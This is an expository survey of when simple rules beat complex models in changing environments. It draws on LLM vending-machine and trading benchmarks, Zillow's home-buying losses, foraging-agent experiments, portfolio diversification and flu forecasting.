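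*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared language models against a fixed rule that plans for delays. Each agent ran 20 vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Orders took three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to restock a machine cost 35 yuan. The rule estimated demand from the previous 30 days, allowed for delivery time and goods already on order, and set stock levels by comparing the cost of running out with the cost of leftovers. For example, if a missed sale costs 3 and an unsold item costs 1, the rule stocks enough to meet demand 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent, of the time. The extra stock acts as a reserve, as cash does in EnterpriseArena.

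The rule finished with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three of its runs and averaged 309,000, while the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital, so staying solvent was no longer the difficulty. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, but its shelves were empty on a quarter of machine-days. Kimi K3 overstocked in one run. It placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, including another 80 units of a product that wasn't selling, when it already had 2,158 of them.

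Daily growth was slower near the end than near the beginning in 13 of the 15 runs. Shi and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the agents failed to learn, because conditions and stock levels had also changed.

Trading agents pose a related measurement problem because a short test may cover only one kind of market. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) introduces FINSABER, a system that tests language-model strategies, conventional trading rules and reinforcement-learning methods on historical data over a series of time windows. One comparison covers October 2022 to June 2023, a period taken from an earlier study of the trading system FinCon. A good result over those eight months can't show how the strategy would perform after the market turned.

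### Zillow's home-buying programme

The American property company Zillow faced a delay of this kind with real money. Its Zillow Offers programme bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the programme. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It also expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Although Zillow had seen its mistake, it still had 9,800 homes to sell and was committed by contract to buying 8,200 more (Fortune, 2021).

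Part of the problem was Zillow's price forecasts. To make an offer, it had to predict what a home would sell for three to six months later. On its earnings call, executives said the return per home had swung from a gain of 5.76 per cent to an expected loss of 5 to 7 per cent. Zillow's target was to stay within 2 per cent of breaking even, so its forecasts had missed in both directions. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," chief executive Rich Barton said (Inman, 2021).

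Management decided how many homes to buy based on those forecasts. In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). At that rate, a company that takes three to six months to resell a home buys between 9,700 and 19,400 homes before it learns what the first one was worth. The same forecasting errors would have cost a smaller programme much less.

Zillow had also bought homes faster than it could handle them. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* reports that the company blamed its low third-quarter revenue on limited capacity for renovation and resale, and that it had paused purchases in October for operational reasons. The longer a home waited for repairs, the further ahead Zillow had to forecast its price. Managers also decided to close the programme. Barton argued that, with forecasts this unreliable, reaching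 the scale needed for steady profits would take too much equity, according to a second Fortune article (2021).

Zillow made these statements to explain a loss to its investors, and they don't show how much of the loss came from the forecasts and how much from the pace of buying. They also don't show that the pricing model relied on a shortcut, such as assuming that recent price rises would continue. The forecasts made during the closure were also wrong, but this time they were too pessimistic. In its February 2022 shareholder letter, Zillow reported that the remaining homes were selling faster and on better terms than it had projected.

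## Foraging agents and when a simple rule is enough

In the vending-machine test, a fixed stocking rule finished with more money than four of the five language models. A simple strategy can therefore cope with a changing environment, sometimes better than an elaborate one. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) investigates when memory and planning become worthwhile, using an agent that has to find food in a landscape that changes every day.

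### Finding food among moving barriers

Every day the agent leaves home in the middle of a grid and must reach food in one corner. In the main test, the grid measures 15 × 15 cells, barriers fill 30 per cent of it, and about a tenth of the barriers move overnight. The agent sees only the four cells next to it. It estimates its position by counting its moves, but 2 per cent of moves go wrong. For instance, the agent may move two cells instead of one. It doesn't correct its count for these errors, so the estimate gets worse over the day.

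The agents combine several strategies:

- **Wandering.** The agent moves at random. In a better version, it never turns straight back unless it has to.
- **Least-visited cell.** The agent moves to the neighbouring cell it has visited least that day, and forgets its counts overnight.
- **Smell.** The agent senses which moves would bring it closer to the food and makes one of them. This needs no memory, but it fails when barriers block all those moves.
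- **Yesterday's path.** At each position, the agent repeats the last move it made there the day before.
- **Map.** The agent remembers what it saw in each cell for up to five days and learns how far to trust memories of each age. If a tenth of the barriers move every night, one seen yesterday is still there with a probability of about 0.9, and one seen two days ago with a probability of about 0.81. The agent uses such estimates to draw a likely map, calculates a route and plans again when it meets an unexpected barrier.

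Smell, yesterday's path and the map can all fail, so agents that use them alternate with a fallback strategy, doubling the time for each attempt. The table shows steps to food over 20 days on each of 50 grids.

| Strategy | Average | Typical day | Worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering | 1,965 | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| Wandering without turning back | 536 | 329 | 5,700 |
| Least-visited cell | 250 | 198 | 1,500 |
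| Yesterday's path, then least-visited cell | 209 | 155 | 1,700 |
| Smell, then wandering without turning back | 200 | 37 | 3,300 |
| Smell, then least-visited cell | 99 | 33 | 1,800 |
| Map, then least-visited cell | 80 | 35 | 1,700 |
| Complete knowledge | 15.5 | 14 | 51 |

On a typical day, following the smell was as quick as planning with a map. The map agent had a better average mainly because it had fewer very long days. Its average includes the first day, when it didn't yet know where the food was, and falls to 50 without the first day or so.

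### When the map is worth having

Without slips, the map agent's advantage grew with more barriers or a larger grid, until the agent that combined smell with wandering needed over 30 times as many steps. As slips became more common, the map agent lost its lead and eventually fell behind. A larger grid could make this worse because a longer trip is more likely to include a slip. At a slip rate of 2 per cent, the shortest trip on the small grid (14 moves) has a 25 per cent chance of including at least one slip, compared with 62 per cent for the shortest trip on a 50 × 50 grid (about 48 moves).

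Madani and colleagues conclude that memory and planning help more as the task gets harder, as long as the environment doesn't change too much and the agent isn't too uncertain about its position. This trend is convincing, but the thirtyfold figure depends on comparing the map agent with a weak smell agent. Replacing wandering with the least-visited rule halved the smell agent's average in the main test, but the tests on larger grids didn't include that version. The doubling schedule also made the smell agent perform worse. When each of its strategies ran for a fixed 20 steps at a time instead, its average fell from 200 to 127, while the map agent's hardly changed. On the other hand, the smell agent had a sense that the map agent lacked, and its sense of direction was never wrong.

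The researchers also tried DQN, the neural-network method from the Atari tests, but its added complexity didn't help by itself. On an empty grid with no changes or slips, DQN averaged 80 steps over the first 20 days and needed far longer to approach the shortest route. With barriers in a tenth of the cells, its learning became unstable, and on some grids it still took tens of thousands of steps after several days.

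### Yesterday's path and today's smell

Repeating yesterday's path and following the smell are both simple, but they respond very differently to change.

| Strategy (each with the least-visited rule as fallback) | No changes or slips | 10% of barriers move, 2% slips | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's path | 39 | 209 | 5.4 times |
| Map | 18 | 80 | 4.4 times |
| Smell | 70 | 99 | 1.4 times |

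When the environment is stable, repeating yesterday's path easily outperforms following smell, but when the environment changes, it takes twice as many steps. Repeating the path is a habit, because the agent reuses actions that worked under past conditions. Following smell instead relies on the food's current direction. The delivery agent that always takes the bridge also acts out of habit, while the one that takes the faster road responds to current conditions.

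An agent can also follow an outdated map out of habit. When the researchers stopped updating the map agent's memory after ten days, its performance worsened as the barriers kept moving.

Relying on the latest information can also be a mistake. In another test, the food alternated between two corners. A map agent that remembered only one day looked in the wrong corner every morning and averaged 178 steps, slightly more than the agent that combined smell with wandering. With a two-day memory, it averaged 28. When the food appeared at random in one of four corners, even a ten-day memory only reduced the average to 129. How much an agent should remember therefore depends on the pattern of change as well as its speed.

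### Bias, variance and a drifting average

An estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the error that would remain if the agent averaged many estimates, each made from fresh data. Variance measures how much those estimates would differ from one another. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

For example, a shop wants to predict its average sales for tomorrow. The average rises by d units a day, and actual sales vary around it with a standard deviation of σ. If the shop uses the mean of the last n days, its data are (n + 1)/2 days old on average, so the expected squared error is

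d²(n + 1)²/4 + σ²/n.

A larger n reduces the variance but increases the bias. Comparing this with the error for n = 1 shows that yesterday's figure alone beats the mean of the last n days when

d > 2σ / √(n(n + 3)).

For n = 20, the drift must exceed 0.093σ. If σ is 10 units, yesterday's figure predicts better once average sales change by more than 0.93 units a day, which is far too little to notice from one day to the next. The table shows the expected squared error for several speeds of drift. The last column is for a straight line fitted to the last 20 days and extended to tomorrow.

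| Drift per day | Yesterday only | Mean of 5 days | Mean of 20 days | Line through 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 21.6 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 21.6 |
| 1 | 101 | 29 | 115.3 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 125 | 245 | 2,761 | 21.6 |

At a drift of 1 unit a day, yesterday's figure beats the 20-day mean, but the five-day mean is much better than either. Choosing how many days to average involves the same compromise as choosing the length of a sliding window. Yesterday's figure beats every longer mean only if the drift exceeds 0.63σ, or 6.3 units, a day.

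The straight line does best in all three rows with drift, because its assumption that sales change at a steady rate is correct. If the trend reversed, the line would continue in the old direction for days. When there is no drift, estimating a slope as well as a level raises the error from 5 to 21.6.

Estimation error grows with the number of quantities a model has to estimate from the same data. In ordinary linear regression, the variance of the fitted values averages σ²p/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise, p is the number of quantities and n is the number of observations. With ten quantities and 1,000 days of data, this average is 1 per cent of σ². If conditions changed recently and only the last 20 days are still relevant, it rises to 50 per cent.

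### Dividing money equally

Investors face this problem when they spread money over several assets. The standard method, mean–variance optimisation, is meant to find the best balance between expected return and risk. It requires estimates of each asset's average return and variance and of the covariance between each pair, which comes to 350 estimates for 25 assets. The 1/N rule splits the money equally among the assets and requires no estimates.

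DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. No model consistently beat 1/N on returns not used to fit it, whether judged by return relative to risk, value to a cautious investor or the amount of trading required. The researchers concluded that estimation error more than cancelled the gain from optimising.

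The averages are especially hard to estimate. If an asset's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error of its average after ten years is 0.46 points a month. Reducing that to 0.1 points would take 2,500 months of data, or more than 200 years, and few companies stay the same for that long.

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that 1/N looks better only because researchers estimated expected returns from short, recent samples, which often gave implausible figures. With longer samples, or even very simple assumptions, optimised portfolios usually did better. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) adds that an investor with only modest forecasting ability benefits substantially from optimising. But *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and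 Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison and found 1/N still hard to beat.

These positions are compatible because optimisation helps when the investor has good information about the future, while 1/N is hard to beat when the only information is a short and noisy record. Longer samples help only as far as the distant past still resembles the present. The 1/N rule doesn't track change, but it is robust because its equal shares don't depend on estimates that could go out of date.

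### Predicting flu from one number

Google Flu Trends used how often people made certain searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits related to flu. Its designers picked 45 search terms from 50 million and fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007. It missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, which began outside the usual winter season. Google then raised the number of terms to about 160, and the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks between 2011 and 2013. Google closed the service in 2015 after two more updates.

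*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with the rule that this week's flu incidence will equal last week's official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. These results used the final, corrected official figures, which nobody had at the time. With the figures as first published, the rule was still more accurate, with an average error of 0.27 points against 0.42.

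Their explanation is partly the one above. The rule has no quantities to estimate, so fitting adds no variance, and it adjusts to a new outbreak within a week. The search data had another weakness, because news about flu can make healthy people search for it. Google kept the details of its model secret, so nobody can work out how much each factor contributed.

Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, objects that the rule won because it adapts, not because it is simple. Suppose the average jumps from μ to μ* without warning. A model built around μ will be wrong by about μ* − μ every week until someone updates it, however many variables it has. The rule makes that error only once, because it copies last week's figure, which reflects the jump from the second week on. But it also copies last week's random variation, which doubles the variance of its errors.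 It is therefore more accurate than a model that uses the exact old average when the jump is larger than one standard deviation of the noise.

A simple model can also fail to adapt. Always predicting the long-run average is about as simple as a forecast can be, but it stays wrong after a jump. Katsikopoulos and colleagues themselves found that copying the figure from the same week a year earlier gave an average error of 0.73 points, almost twice Google's. Copying last year's figure is a habit, like repeating yesterday's path. Castle points out that even the successful rule always lags behind an epidemic that is growing exponentially.

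Modern forecasts do better than the rule. Since 2021, American teams have forecast weekly hospital admissions for flu up to four weeks ahead, and the organisers compare their forecasts with a baseline that repeats the latest figure. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) found that only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, but 12 of 18 did in the second. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) examined three seasons from 2022 to 2025. Nationally, the baseline's error score was 36 to 78 per cent higher than that of the official combined forecast, which takes the median of all the teams' predictions.

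That combined forecast gives every team equal weight, as 1/N does with assets. Frutos and colleagues tried giving more weight to teams that had recently done well. In the 2024–25 season, when admissions rose and fell quickly, a weighted mean based on the last two weeks cut the national error score by 20 per cent, while a weighted median based on six weeks raised it by 8 per cent. In 2022–23, weighted means based on four or six weeks had error scores about 3.5 times as high as the equal-weight median. A weighted version scored best in every season, but it was not consistently the same one, so the researchers suggest that equal weights may be preferable for now.

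A team's past record can be a poor guide to its future performance. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes an AI model that ranked 24th of 27 on average error in 2023–24 and first of 36 a year later, after its developers improved it.

### Matching the rule to the environment

Psychologists who study heuristics use the term ecological rationality for the view that a strategy is good or bad only relative to a particular environment. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, accept that simple models do better in some situations and complex models in others, and say the task is to map out which. They expect simple rules to do well where conditions change quickly and unpredictably, and complex models where conditions are stable.

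The foraging results only partly fit this view. Frequent slips favoured the simple smell rule, but so did an easy task, and the map agent still outperformed the smell rule when a moderate number of barriers moved. An agent also has to find out which environment it is in. *Reconstructing the Bayesian Adaptive Toolbox* reports that existing models cannot easily explain how people learn and choose heuristics when conditions change.

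### Fixed strategies in altered games

*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) tested how fixed strategies perform when a game changes. Ten poker strategies played one another for 1,000 hands per pair, first under the normal rules of two-player Texas Hold'em and then under five altered versions. Making the players swap hands before showing them changed each player's share of the money by about 9 percentage points on average. Allowing only "all-in" or "fold" after the first shared cards changed it by about 7. Reordering the values of the hands or cards, or removing the low cards, had less effect.

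A strategy that picked its actions at random had the highest average score across the altered games. It ignores the cards, so a new ranking doesn't change how it plays. It probably also benefited from weak opponents. Six of the other nine strategies always fold after the first shared cards if an opponent bets everything, and the random strategy sometimes bets everything.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the study's standard version, each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Kejriwal and colleagues had 30 strategies play one another for 100 rounds per pair, then repeated the tournament with 20 altered sets of payoffs.

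The effect again depended on which change was made. Multiplying every payoff by 100 made no difference. In another version, a lone cooperator got 15,200 points and a lone defector 1,110, and cooperative strategies rose to the top of the rankings. Across all 20 versions, the average scores of the strategies that always cooperate or always defect ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65, where 0.5 means doing as well as one's opponents. The score of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, hardly varied.

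This stability probably comes largely from the scoring, which compares each player only with its opponent. Because tit for tat copies its opponent's previous move, the number of rounds in which it alone cooperates can differ by at most one from the number in which it alone defects. Its total is therefore nearly equal to its opponent's, whatever the payoffs are. In one altered version, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. Tit for tat doesn't take payoffs into account, so two tit-for-tat players would still cooperate in every round and earn 100 points each instead of 600, but their relative score would stay at 0.5.
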